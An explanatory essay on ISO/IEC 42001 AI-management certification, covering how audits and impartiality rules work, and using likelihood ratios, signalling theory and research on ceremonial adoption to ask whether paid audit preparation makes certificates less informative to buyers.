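# Audit preparation and what certification tells outsiders about AI safety

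## How certification works and who helps organisations pass

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs one part of its work, such as quality control or environmental protection, including who is responsible for what, which risks staff assess and what records they keep. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard of this kind for artificial intelligence. Organisations that want a certificate often pay consultants or software firms to prepare them for the audit, which raises the question of whether this help makes the certificate less informative to the people who rely on it.

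Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI tool for sorting loan applications, and one supplier sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with its offer. Some large buyers insist on one. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft, which requires the certificate of some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. Sigman works for Schellman, a US firm that audits companies against the standard. The bank cannot walk through the supplier's offices, question its engineers or read its incident log. This makes it an outsider, meaning anyone who relies on a certificate without being able to inspect the organisation, whether a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a member of the public. The certificate directly supports only the conclusion that an auditor came and found nothing left to correct. A more trusting buyer would also conclude that the supplier's engineers assess the harm a system might cause before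 they release it, including in months when no auditor is due, which is what the bank needs to know.

### What the certificate covers

Most of what researchers know about such certificates comes from two older standards. ISO 9001, on quality, is for organisations that need to show they can consistently supply products and services that meet customers' requirements and the law. In the final draft of the current edition, ISO (2026) describes the requirements as generic, meant for any organisation whatever its size or trade. ISO 14001 is the equivalent for environmental management, and ESG Today's *ISO Releases New Version of Flagship Environmental Management Standard* puts the number of certified organisations at more than 670,000. ISO revised both standards in 2026, launching the new ISO 9001 on 16 September (ISO, 2026). Holders of certificates to the 2015 edition of ISO 14001 must move to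 the new edition before May 2029, according to *New edition of ISO 14001 released*, a notice from DNV, a large certification firm. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern for organisations that build, supply or use AI, with requirements on areas such as risk, data and the life cycle of AI systems.

All three are management-system standards, which set requirements for policies and procedures. They contain no technical specifications for products, as Dick, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Tarí (2013) point out in *A Review of the Literature to Understand Diversity in ISO 9001 Adoption*. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for firms that certify, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and "is effectively implemented". So a company with good procedures that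 its staff ignore falls short of what the certificate is meant to show.

Software companies often send buyers a SOC 2 report instead of a certificate, and the two are easy to confuse. SOC 2 is an attestation, in which a firm of certified public accountants examines a company's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and reports its opinion. As Sigman notes, those criteria contain no specific requirements for governing AI, although a company can have AI controls included in the examination.

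A product test examines the product itself. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives blood tests, in which a laboratory analyses particular characteristics of a sample, as an example of testing, and regular fire extinguisher checks as an example of inspection. For the bank, a product test would mean running the loan tool on a few thousand past applications and counting its mistakes. The tool could do badly on that test even if its supplier held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or do well even if the supplier had hardly any management system.

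### Who does what, and who pays

ISO writes standards, in this case with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but it does not certify anyone. Certification bodies audit organisations and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. They review a certifier's procedures and its auditors' competence, and they watch an audit team at work on a client's premises, which is called a witness audit. According to Sigman, this happens every year. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) sits above the accreditation bodies. It took over as the international authority on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

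| Party | What it does | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter (ISO, IEC) | Writes the standard | Sales of the text and fees from national members |
| Accreditation body | Checks and approves certification bodies | Largely the certification bodies |
| Certification body | Audits the client and issues the certificate | The client |
| Consultant or software firm | Gets the client ready for the audit | The client |
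| Client | Runs the management system | Its own customers |

Outsiders do not hire anyone in this chain. *Labeling Schemes or Labeling Scams?* (Mil-Homens, 2011), a dissertation that draws on interviews with environmental auditors, describes the same structure for ISO 14001 and identifies where inspectors depend economically on the parties they inspect. The clearest example is the certification body's dependence on its client, since a company that dislikes its certifier can switch to another.

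Accreditation is voluntary, and unaccredited certifiers can also issue certificates. Sigman recalls one organisation that claimed to be the first certified to ISO/IEC 42001 before the standard's final draft had come out. A buyer can guard against this by looking the supplier up in CertSearch, an online database that, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*, holds only accredited certificates. The search shows whether the certificate is genuine and current, but not how the supplier's engineers work day to day.

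### The certification cycle

A company seeking certification starts work well before the auditor does. For ISO 14001, ESG Today says, it usually begins with a gap analysis, which compares what the company does with what the standard requires. It then builds the system, runs internal audits and holds management reviews. Much of the paid help comes in these months. When the company applies, the certification body reviews the application, works out how much audit time is needed, picks a team and draws up a plan.

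The audit has two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor mainly reviews documents, including policies, procedures and the design of the client's system, to judge whether the client is ready for the full audit. According to Sigman, this typically takes a day or two for ISO/IEC 42001. Stage 2 is the main audit, usually on site, and lasts one to three weeks depending on how much of the organisation the certificate will cover. Auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that people follow the procedures. If auditors notice that a company's practice differs from its paperwork, it should be at this stage.

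When a client fails to meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. The client analyses the cause and corrects the problem, and the certification body checks that the correction works before deciding, based on the auditor's report, whether to issue the certificate. An initial failure therefore often delays certification rather than preventing it, and an outsider who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the company passed easily or had to fix several problems first.

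The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years the auditors return for a surveillance visit, shorter than the original audit, to reassess how the system is operating and sample some of the controls. A full recertification audit then starts a new cycle. The certification body may also carry out special audits between visits, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate. But auditors are present for only a few weeks out of the three years. The rest of the time, the bank relies on what they saw then and on the client's duty to report important changes.

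### What the rules allow a certifier to sell

The bank would have good reason to discount a certificate from a firm that had also written the supplier's procedures. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook quoted above, forbids certifiers from doing both. The June 2015 edition (ISO/IEC, 2015) is still current, although a periodic review of it closed on 5 March 2026. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* confirms that this edition applies to ISO/IEC 42001 as well as to the older standards.

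European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* reproduces the clause that bars a certification body from offering management-system consultancy. The ban extends to every part of the same legal entity and to any entity under the certifier's organisational control. Consultancy means taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system, for example by writing manuals or giving a company specific advice on how to build one. ACCREDIA, the Italian accreditation body, reads the clause strictly, and its 2019 recommendations rule out consultancy even on standards for which the certifier holds no accreditation. The reason for the ban is that a consultant who has trained and advised a company would find it awkward to refuse it a certificate, as Singapore Accreditation Council's *Considerations for Procurement of Consultancy Services and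 Conformity Assessment Services* explains.

The rules are looser for firms that have a relationship with the certifier, such as a sister company in the same corporate group. If such a firm has advised the client, the standard treats this as a significant threat to impartiality, and one recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the advice ended before certifying that client's system. The same gap is the recognised remedy for individual auditors who have consulted for a client, and for internal audits that the certifier carried out. *Expectations regarding Threat to Impartiality from Consultancy Services* (2023), from the medical device regulators' joint audit programme (MDSAP), is stricter. It sets the gap after consultancy at three years and counts a shared brand name between certifier and consultancy as an unacceptable threat.

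Certifiers may not outsource audits to consultancies or market certification and consultancy together. Standards Malaysia's *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020), which restates the rules for certifiers in that country, adds that a certifier must not suggest that certification would be simpler, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant. The certifier must also act to correct consultants who make such claims about it.

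Standards Malaysia allows certifiers to teach general courses, check whether a client is ready for its audit, and point out opportunities for improvement, as long as they don't recommend specific solutions. MDSAP lets certifiers sell mock audits on similar terms, so they may not tell the client how to fix the problems they find. Different auditors should carry out the real audit, and any deficiency found in the mock audit must count in the later grading.

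The standard is more lenient about payment than about consultancy, presumably because the system could not run without payment. Clause 4.2.2 describes a certification body's reliance on fees from the clients it certifies as a potential threat to impartiality, but the standard does not ban the arrangement. Clause 5.3.2, as summarised in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016) by the US accreditation body IAS, requires the certifier to evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its judgement. ACCREDIA accepts even a certifier that works for a single client, provided that the certifier manages the risk in its risk analysis and the accreditor watches it more closely.

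All these clauses bind certification bodies. They do not limit what a consultant with no connection to the certification body may do for a client, and the consultant may even write every procedure that the auditor will read. Audit preparation, meaning paid help from consultants or software to get ready for an audit, is therefore an ordinary and legitimate purchase, and the impartiality rules do not address how it affects the certificate.

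### The argument against preparation

People suspected that effect before AI certification existed. Mil-Homens concluded from the auditors' accounts that organisations with no real motivation could obtain an "empty" environmental certificate. In Dick and colleagues' review, the management scholar Olivier Boiral likens ISO 9001 certification to a degree that companies earn by passing a predictable exam. The argument for the same worry about AI certification has five premises and a conclusion.

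1. A pass informs outsiders only if organisations that have the practice pass more often than organisations that lack it.
2. Audit preparation narrows that gap.
3. Audit preparation seldom brings the practice about.
4. Auditors do not detect the difference between an organisation that has the practice and one that has only prepared for the audit.
5. AI safety certification shares these conditions.

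Therefore audit preparation erodes what an AI safety certificate tells outsiders.

"The practice" means anything the outsider cares about and the standard requires. For the bank, this might be engineers assessing possible harms before each release. If suppliers that do this and suppliers that don't were equally likely to get the certificate, the bank would learn nothing about harm assessments from it. Premise 2 holds only if preparation raises the pass rate more for companies that lack the practice than for those that already have it, most of which would have passed anyway.

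Premise 3 is needed because preparation can take two forms. In implementation help, a consultant shows the supplier's engineers how to assess harms and stays until they do it routinely. A supplier that then passes has the practice its certificate implies. In cosmetic preparation, a consultant drafts the assessment forms, coaches the staff for their interviews and leaves. The supplier is then more likely to pass, but its releases go ahead as before. Having the documents and the certificate without changing daily practice is called ceremonial adoption. The argument holds only if cosmetic preparation is the common kind.

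The argument also assumes, in premise 4, that auditors miss the coaching. An auditor who could reliably tell coached answers from experienced ones would fail the second supplier in stage 2, and the supplier would have paid the consultant for nothing. The premise concerns both the auditors' skill and, given who pays them, their willingness to look.

The conclusion is a matter of degree, since preparation could make a certificate less valuable to the bank and still leave it worth having. Premise 5 extends the argument from quality and environmental management, where researchers have a long record of certificates to study, to AI, where certificates are only a few years old. If AI audits work differently, for instance because auditors can test a company's systems directly, the first four premises could be true of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 without giving the bank a reason to doubt its supplier's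 certificate.

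## How much a pass should change an outsider's mind

The first premise of the argument comes down to one number. Call an organisation sound if it has the practice the outsider cares about, and unsound if it lacks it. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a pass is for a sound organisation than for an unsound one:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | practice) / P(pass | no practice)

P(pass | practice) is the proportion of sound organisations that pass the audit, and P(pass | no practice) is the proportion of unsound ones that do. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the ratio works as a multiplier:

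odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the bank thinks its AI supplier is as likely to be sound as unsound, so the odds are 1 to 1. A certificate with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so premise 1 is true by arithmetic. Whether premise 2 is true depends on the actual pass rates.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the bank thought only one supplier in ten was sound, a certificate with the same ratio of 4 would raise the probability that the supplier was sound to just 31%.

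### One hundred organisations

Suppose 100 organisations apply for certification and 50 of them are sound. Without preparation, 80% of the sound organisations and 20% of the unsound ones pass (these rates are made up). The certificate holders are then 40 sound organisations and 10 unsound ones, a ratio of 4 to 1, so 80% of certified organisations are sound.

Now suppose everyone buys cosmetic preparation, and the pass rates rise to 95% for sound organisations and 60% for unsound ones. On average, 47.5 sound and 30 unsound organisations get the certificate. The ratio drops to about 1.6, so a bank that started from even odds should put the chance that a certified organisation is sound at only 61%.

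| Scenario | Sound organisations | Pass rate, sound / unsound | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Sound share of those that pass | Sound share of those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 50 | 80% / 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Cosmetic preparation | 50 | 95% / 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Cosmetic preparation, and 25 more organisations adopt the practice | 75 | 95% / 60% | 1.6 | 83% | 27% |
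| Preparation only stops sound organisations failing on paperwork | 50 | 95% / 20% | 4.75 | 83% | 6% |

A small rise in the unsound organisations' pass rate is enough to lower the ratio. Preparation can raise the sound organisations' pass rate from 80% to at most 100%, a factor of 1.25. If it also raises the unsound organisations' rate from 20% to more than 25%, the ratio falls even if every sound organisation passes. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for audits that most sound organisations pass without preparation. Where many of them fail for lack of documents, preparation has more room to raise their pass rate.

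Preparation might also do some good. Suppose the consultants persuade 25 of the 50 unsound organisations to adopt the practice before the audit, and sound and unsound organisations still pass at rates of 95% and 60%. About 83% of certified organisations are then sound, which is higher than before the consultants were involved. The ratio of the pass rates is still about 1.6, so the improvement comes from the starting odds. Three in four organisations are now sound before the bank looks at any certificates, and a certificate adds only eight percentage points to that.

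In the last scenario, preparation helps only organisations like a supplier whose engineers assess harms carefully but never write anything down. Again, 83% of certified organisations are sound, but the ratio rises to 4.75, so a certificate raises the bank's confidence from 50% to 83%.

"Certified organisations are better" and "the certificate is more informative" are therefore different claims. A bank that has already decided to buy only from certified suppliers can be equally happy with either of the last two scenarios. A bank that is still deciding whether to ask for a certificate should care about the ratio, because at 1.6 it would lose little by not asking, although the demand for certificates may be why the suppliers hired the consultants. Evidence that certified firms perform well can't by itself show which claim is true.

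Cosmetic preparation makes a pass less informative but a failure more so. Without preparation, an unsound organisation is four times as likely to fail as a sound one (80% against 20%). With cosmetic preparation it is eight times as likely (40% against 5%), since an organisation that fails even after coaching is probably in bad shape. This gain doesn't make up for the weaker evidence from passes. Someone who used the results to classify all 100 organisations as sound or unsound would get 80 right without preparation, and on average 67.5 with it.

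Outsiders seldom see failures, because most clients that fail at first can correct the problems and still get the certificate. A supplier without one may have failed or may never have applied. If another 100 organisations, half of them sound, had never applied, then under cosmetic preparation 43% of all uncertified organisations would be sound. That is close to the original 50%, so a missing certificate should lower the bank's confidence in a supplier only slightly.

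### Why a pass might cost the unsound more

The example takes the pass rates as given. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, offers an explanation of why good and bad candidates would get different results. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Less productive applicants can study too, so why should the employer learn anything from a diploma?

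Spence assumes that education costs more for less productive workers. In his numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level y\* and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises pay by 1, so it is worthwhile for less productive workers only if y\* is below 1, and for more productive workers only if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer is right to treat the diploma as a sign of higher productivity.

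Education in this example teaches nothing useful. By the same logic, a certificate could be informative even if no organisation changed anything to get it, as long as certification cost unsound organisations sufficiently more than it cost sound ones.

A diploma stops conveying information if it costs both groups the same. Suppose the groups are equally large and the diploma costs everyone 0.4. The employer pays diploma holders 1.5, their average worth, and pays everyone else 1. Everyone then gets a diploma, because going without one would save 0.4 but lose 0.5 in pay. Spence describes the result as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". The same could happen with AI suppliers if large buyers insisted on a certificate and preparation made it cheap for every supplier to get one. Getting certified would be worthwhile for each supplier, but the likelihood ratio of a pass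 would be 1.

The cost condition seems plausible when suppliers prepare for certification without outside help. A sound supplier mostly has to write down what its engineers already do, while an unsound one has to build the practice or invent a convincing record of it. Ready-made documents and coaching save the unsound supplier more work, so this kind of cosmetic preparation would undermine the signal. Spence also points out that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest in it and it may stop being a signal. Similarly, if implementation help were so good that every supplier adopted the practice, the certificate would be uninformative, but this wouldn't be a problem for the bank.

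The model also fits badly because Spence's employers find out after hiring how productive their workers are and revise their beliefs about diplomas accordingly. The bank might use a loan tool for years without discovering whether anyone assessed its harms before release, so it could go on treating the certificate as if the ratio were 4 long after preparation had brought it down to 1.6.

Spence's model also has nobody who earns money from issuing diplomas. *Signaling Design*, by Camboni, Niu and colleagues, adds schools that charge fees and choose how closely to monitor their students. A school with a monopoly chooses a signal that carries little information and keeps the gains. Competing schools try to attract the ablest students by helping them stand out, so their signals are more informative. Certification bodies do compete, which is somewhat encouraging, but competition would make their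 certificates more informative only if buyers cared which certifier issued them. If the bank accepts any accredited certificate, a supplier gains nothing from choosing a strict auditor.

### Organisations that are better at passing

Spence's two groups of workers differ in only one way, but organisations also differ in how good they are at audits. A large company with a compliance department can look much better on paper than a start-up whose engineers are just as careful. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this kind of problem by giving each agent two traits. Its natural action is what it would do if no one were judging it, and its gaming ability is how easily it can push its visible behaviour above that level.

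In a related paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simple formula for what the outsider sees:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the visible result, η (eta) is the natural action, γ (gamma) is gaming ability, m is how easy the result is to manipulate, and β (beta) is how strongly the outsider's decision depends on the result.

Suppose one supplier has a natural action of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, and a second has 4 and 5. When nothing depends on the result, mβ is 0 and the first supplier correctly leads by 6 to 4. When mβ is 0.5, both score 6.5, and when it is 1, the second leads by 9 to 7. The difference in gaming ability blurs the signal. If both suppliers had the same gaming ability, their results would rise by the same amount and the first would keep its lead. If the two traits vary equally across suppliers and are unrelated, the share of the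 variation in results that reflects natural actions is 1/(1 + (mβ)²), which is a half when mβ is 1 and a fifth when it is 2.

The main result of *Muddled Information* is that observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions as the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier. Both could happen at once in certification, because the stakes rise when a company of Microsoft's size requires the certificate from suppliers, and consultants make a good result easier to produce. Showing a certification result to more observers can also make it less informative for those already using it. If other banks started to demand the certificate, the first bank might learn less from it.

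Frankel and Kartik's remedy is for the outsider to commit to relying on the result less than the data seem to justify. In one of their illustrations, an outsider who keeps adjusting to the data settles on a weight of 0.7. If the outsider commits to 0.6 instead, agents manipulate less and the data improve enough to justify a weight of 0.75. The outsider has to stay at 0.6 anyway, because raising the weight would bring the manipulation back. A regulator or a very large buyer might be able to keep that commitment. A single bank probably can't, since suppliers prepare for the whole market and a bank that ignores useful data on its own is at a disadvantage to its competitors.

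The argument that preparation harms certificates assumes that the outsider doesn't value gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, note that the argument reverses if the outsider wants to reward that ability. Evidence from Brazil suggests that this caveat matters. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a national school-leaving exam that had been used to measure high school quality. Between 2009 and 2017, federal universities switched to it for admissions, at different times in different states, so similar students took the same exam with very different stakes.

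The gap in average scores between private and public school students widened by roughly 10% when the stakes went up. The gains were especially large at private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation, which looks like gaming. Yet the scores also became more informative. Their correlation with whether students stayed in college and graduated rose by roughly 10–30%, depending on the measure. This was true even among students on the same college programmes, so it wasn't just that higher scores had got people into better universities. (The results for later earnings were inconclusive.)

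The Brazilian students had to do the learning themselves and improved across a wide range of skills useful at college, so their preparation was closer to implementation help than to cosmetic preparation. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that preparation lowers the likelihood ratio just because it raises the number of passes. A supplier's willingness to pay for help could also suggest that it takes the subject seriously.

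### Making the test harder to fake

Another approach is to accept that people will cheat and design the test around it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, have in mind cases like car makers that used hidden software to cut emissions during official tests. In their model, someone who wants approval can secretly falsify what goes into the test, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. The test designer knows these costs and chooses the test in advance.

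Suppose suppliers range from 0 to 100 in how well they assess harms, and the bank wants only those at 50 or above. Approval is worth 1 to a supplier, and each point of faking reduces that gain by 0.05, so faking is worthwhile up to 20 points. If the pass mark is 50, suppliers at 30 or above will pass. If the designer raises it to 70, only suppliers that are really at 50 or above will find it worthwhile to reach that mark, and the bank gets exactly the suppliers it wants. But sound suppliers between 50 and 70 then have to exaggerate to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test has to rely on it.

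In this model, cosmetic preparation lowers the cost of faking. When faking costs 0.02 a point, the pass mark has to rise to 100 to deter it. Below that cost, no mark on the scale is high enough. The best test then gives some unsound suppliers a chance of approval, so that they have no reason to fake a top score. If faking gets cheaper still, the test also rejects some sound suppliers at random. When faking is free, every supplier has the same chance of approval, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

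It seems reasonable to assume that bigger lies take more effort, since a supplier with half a management system has less to invent than one with nothing. Other parts of the model fit certification less well. A certifier can't choose the pass mark, because it audits against a standard that ISO wrote, and it can't reject conforming clients at random. The model also treats the supplier's real quality as fixed, which leaves out the effect of implementation help. That omission affects the choice of test. According to *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), whether a single test is better than a sequence of tests depends on whether the person tested manipulates the results or invests in real improvement.

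Certification also involves repeated audits. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an examiner who can keep testing a candidate before deciding, while a bad candidate can pay to mimic a good one. If the examiner can't commit to future actions, the need to deter mimicry limits how intensively they can test. They then either decide correctly after a costly delay or decide immediately and risk being wrong. An examiner who can commit keeps the test the same throughout. Certifiers are probably closer to the examiner who can commit, since the rules fix a three-year cycle of visits in advance.

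Perez-Richet and Skreta get their most hopeful results when the person relying on the test can see how much falsification took place. In a simplified version with one sound type and one unsound type, a test with only two results is still no better for that person than no test, but adding a middle result helps a great deal. The designer sets the middle result so that it just barely justifies approval when nobody fakes. Any faking makes it too weak as evidence to justify approval, so a supplier that fakes can no longer count on being approved with a middle result. In their numerical analysis, a test with three results gives that person at least 80% of the value of the best possible test. The best test is worth at least half as much as full information, even when faking costs nothing.

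This assumes perfect detection, which no auditor has. But Perez-Richet and Skreta suggest that a testing agency could publish its result together with the amount of falsification it detected. The bank could get roughly equivalent information about a certificate by asking its supplier for the full audit report, including the nonconformities, and a list of the documents a consultant wrote.

However, Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) shows that a less detailed score can improve predictions. People who see every detail can't avoid reacting to it, which encourages those being scored to manipulate it. An intermediary can therefore help outsiders by withholding some of the detail. Ball considers only scores that add up weighted features, so the result doesn't apply directly to a pass or fail. But it suggests that if every buyer asked for the full audit report, consultants would start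 preparing clients for the report as well.

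## Ceremonial and substantive adoption of a standard

The calculations above sort suppliers into sound and unsound, but in a real company it is harder to tell whether a practice exists. Engineers might assess harms before large releases but not small ones, or fill in the assessment form a week after the release. Researchers who study ISO standards have dealt with this problem for nearly thirty years, mostly by distinguishing ceremonial (or symbolic) adoption from substantive adoption.

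Dick and colleagues report a definition from Christmann and Taylor's 2006 study of 170 Chinese companies. A certified company has adopted the standard substantively if it has made the prescribed practices part of its daily routines, and symbolically if those routines include none of them. The definition doesn't depend on why the company wanted the certificate, whether anyone meant to deceive, or whether the practices do any good. Christmann and Taylor found that companies based their level of compliance partly on their own capabilities and partly on their customers' preferences, monitoring and expected sanctions. So a bank that follows up on a certificate might get better practice from its suppliers than a bank that just files it.

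A company can also follow some of a standard's requirements every day while ignoring others. It therefore makes more sense for the bank to ask about each requirement separately than to call a supplier's whole adoption ceremonial or substantive.

### Why organisations keep structures they don't use

The idea behind the distinction is ten years older than the first edition of ISO 9001. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) separates an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, positions, programmes and policies, from its people's daily work. Researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody had carried out, even though most theories at the time assumed that formal structures spread because they coordinate complicated work efficiently. If formal structure often fails to guide the work, organisations must have some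 other reason for adopting it.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. People share beliefs about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking what the structures achieve, though a myth in this sense can still be true. No Smoking signs make a building look responsibly run whether or not anyone enforces them. A large employer that arranges no medical care for its workers looks negligent and faces higher insurance premiums and legal liability. Organisations that conform gain support and are more likely to survive, even if the structure does nothing for their efficiency.

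The borrowed structure then conflicts with the work, because its rules are general and the work depends on particular circumstances. For example, a government-prescribed curriculum may not suit the students in a given class. Some of the required activities cost money and produce nothing. Rules from different sources also contradict each other.

Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organisation could deal with a mismatch between its structure and its work, and find a problem with each. It could refuse to conform, but it would lose support. It could conform rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world, but it would then fail in its dealings with the people it depends on. It could admit the mismatch or promise to reform, but both amount to saying that the present structure is no good.

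Organisations instead decouple their formal structure from their work. They keep the structure, let the work vary with practical needs, and avoid comparing the two. Managers delegate to professionals and leave them alone. They set vague goals and keep performance data out of sight, so that, as Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." People inside and outside the organisation assume everyone is acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence.

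Inspection threatens this arrangement because it can expose the gap. Organisations therefore keep inspections to a minimum and make the rest ceremonial. The inspectors often cooperate, and accrediting agencies, boards and governments "accept ceremonially at face value" the credentials they see. This supports premise 4 of the argument against preparation, that auditors don't detect the difference, but the reason may be that a stable relationship with the organisation suits inspectors better than an accurate picture of it, rather than that they lack skill.

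Meyer and Rowan mention highly professional consultants who bring an organisation outside approval, though their fees are hard to justify by any gain in productivity. They also note that as accepted structures become standard, an organisation becomes easy to assemble from ready-made parts. A purchased set of policy templates is an example of such parts.

Meyer and Rowan illustrate their argument with examples and suggest ways to test it, but they report no tests of their own. The argument applies more strongly to some organisations than to others. Car makers have to care about the quality of their cars because customers can inspect them. Schools, government offices and research and development units produce things that are much harder to judge, and they depend more on appearing to be properly run. An AI supplier probably belongs in both groups, because the bank can test the loan tool but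 can't easily judge the quality of the supplier's harm assessments.

Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse, and they don't treat decoupling as fraud or necessarily as a fault. People who commit themselves to the ceremony also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and this informal effort may be the best anyone can do under rules that don't fit.

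### Following the procedure without getting the result

Certified companies invite and pay for inspections, which the theory doesn't quite predict. They may also change their work to suit the inspector. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that political demands for accountability have led organisations to formalise their performance and make it auditable. Audits introduce their own values, and Power thinks the consequences for the audited organisation are often unintended and harmful.

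Suppose the supplier's engineers used to spend an afternoon before each release arguing with the complaints team about what could go wrong. The supplier replaces the argument with a scored form because an auditor can't check an argument that left no record, and the engineers fill in the form carefully every time. This is substantive adoption under Christmann and Taylor's definition, because the daily work matches the procedure, but the form might still catch fewer problems than the argument did.

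Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In the familiar kind, policy–practice decoupling, people don't do what the policy prescribes. In means–ends decoupling, they do what it prescribes but don't achieve the result it was meant to produce. Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more serious of the two today, because organisations are under growing pressure to do what their policies say. They base this judgement on a review of existing research, not on a count of how many organisations have either problem.

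Means–ends decoupling is a risk when it is hard to tell whether a practice produces its intended result. According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor such practices anyway develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their main goals. Researchers also find it hard to tell whether these practices work. On corporate social responsibility, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a shift from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how the programmes affect the environment and society.

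For the bank, the two gaps require different evidence. A more thorough auditor could discover that the engineers skip their harm assessments. But an auditor who confirms that they complete every assessment honestly still won't know whether the assessments catch a loan tool that turns down the wrong people, which a product test is better suited to show. More detailed rules could make things worse, since a uniform procedure is easier to audit but may fit an unusual product badly.

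### What researchers found inside certified organisations

For *ISO 9000* (2003), Boiral interviewed 47 people in Québec, including managers, quality specialists and other employees. The interviews took place outside their workplaces because employees may hesitate to criticise a certified system at work, and the commercial interest in certification encourages idealised accounts of it. Many interviewees were critical of the standard, and their support for it was often superficial.

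Boiral sorted them by their attitudes into ceremonial integrators, quality enthusiasts and dissidents. The enthusiasts often talked about the standard the way managers talk about a successful quality programme, but the other two groups didn't talk about it that way. Boiral thought certification resembled a rite of passage, which each group handled in its own way.

These are groups of people, and a single company may well employ all three, so the study can't show what share of certified companies adopt the standard ceremonially. But it does suggest that an auditor who talks to the quality manager and two enthusiasts will get a different picture from one who happens to meet a dissident. Boiral's 2007 study of nine organisations certified to ISO 14001 found ceremonial behaviour in environmental management as well.

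Peter Walgenbach did fieldwork in 37 organisations in Germany in 1996, when certificates were spreading quickly because customers demanded them. In *Zwischen Showbusiness und Galeere* ("Between Show Business and Galley"), Walgenbach (1998) reports that most of the companies built a façade to look legitimate, as Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts. While building it, however, they discovered that the system was useful for controlling work, and they used it for that. Walgenbach had suspected that companies might find such a use, since certification did little for quality and cost a great deal. One consulting firm with 12 employees reported spending more than 500,000 marks on its own certificate.

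A company can adopt a standard partly for show and still have a working system, though that system may serve a purpose the standard's writers didn't have in mind. An employee whose every step is now documented probably wouldn't call the standard ceremonial, but a customer who wanted better products might not notice any difference.

Companies also decouple their daily practice from a standard for largely internal reasons. Dick and colleagues summarise two case studies from the French computer industry in which staff resisted ISO 9000 because it disturbed informal structures and the balance of power. In *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises*, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral drew on 65 interviews with managers and employees in eight Spanish firms. They concluded that firms tend to adopt the standard symbolically in response to internal circumstances, whereas the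 usual explanation is outside pressure.

Decoupling can also happen without anyone deciding on it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examined how 17 multinational companies responded to stakeholder pressure, using 359 interviews with people inside and outside the companies. Firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

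Someone who doesn't know about a gap between policy and practice can't reveal it to an auditor. If the supplier's head of compliance mistakenly believes that every team assesses harms, an auditor who is good at spotting nervous or rehearsed answers will find nothing wrong with the interview. To find the gap, the auditor would have to visit the teams or compare the dates of the assessments with the dates of the releases.

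### Measuring adoption with surveys

Interviews can show how ceremonial adoption comes about, but they cover few companies. To study hundreds, researchers turn the distinction into a scale of internalisation, the degree to which a company uses the standard's requirements in its daily work. *Internalization of Quality Management Standards* (Tarí, Molina-Azorín and colleagues, 2020) found 26 articles that consider differences in how companies adopt quality standards. More than 800 others treat adoption as a yes or no.

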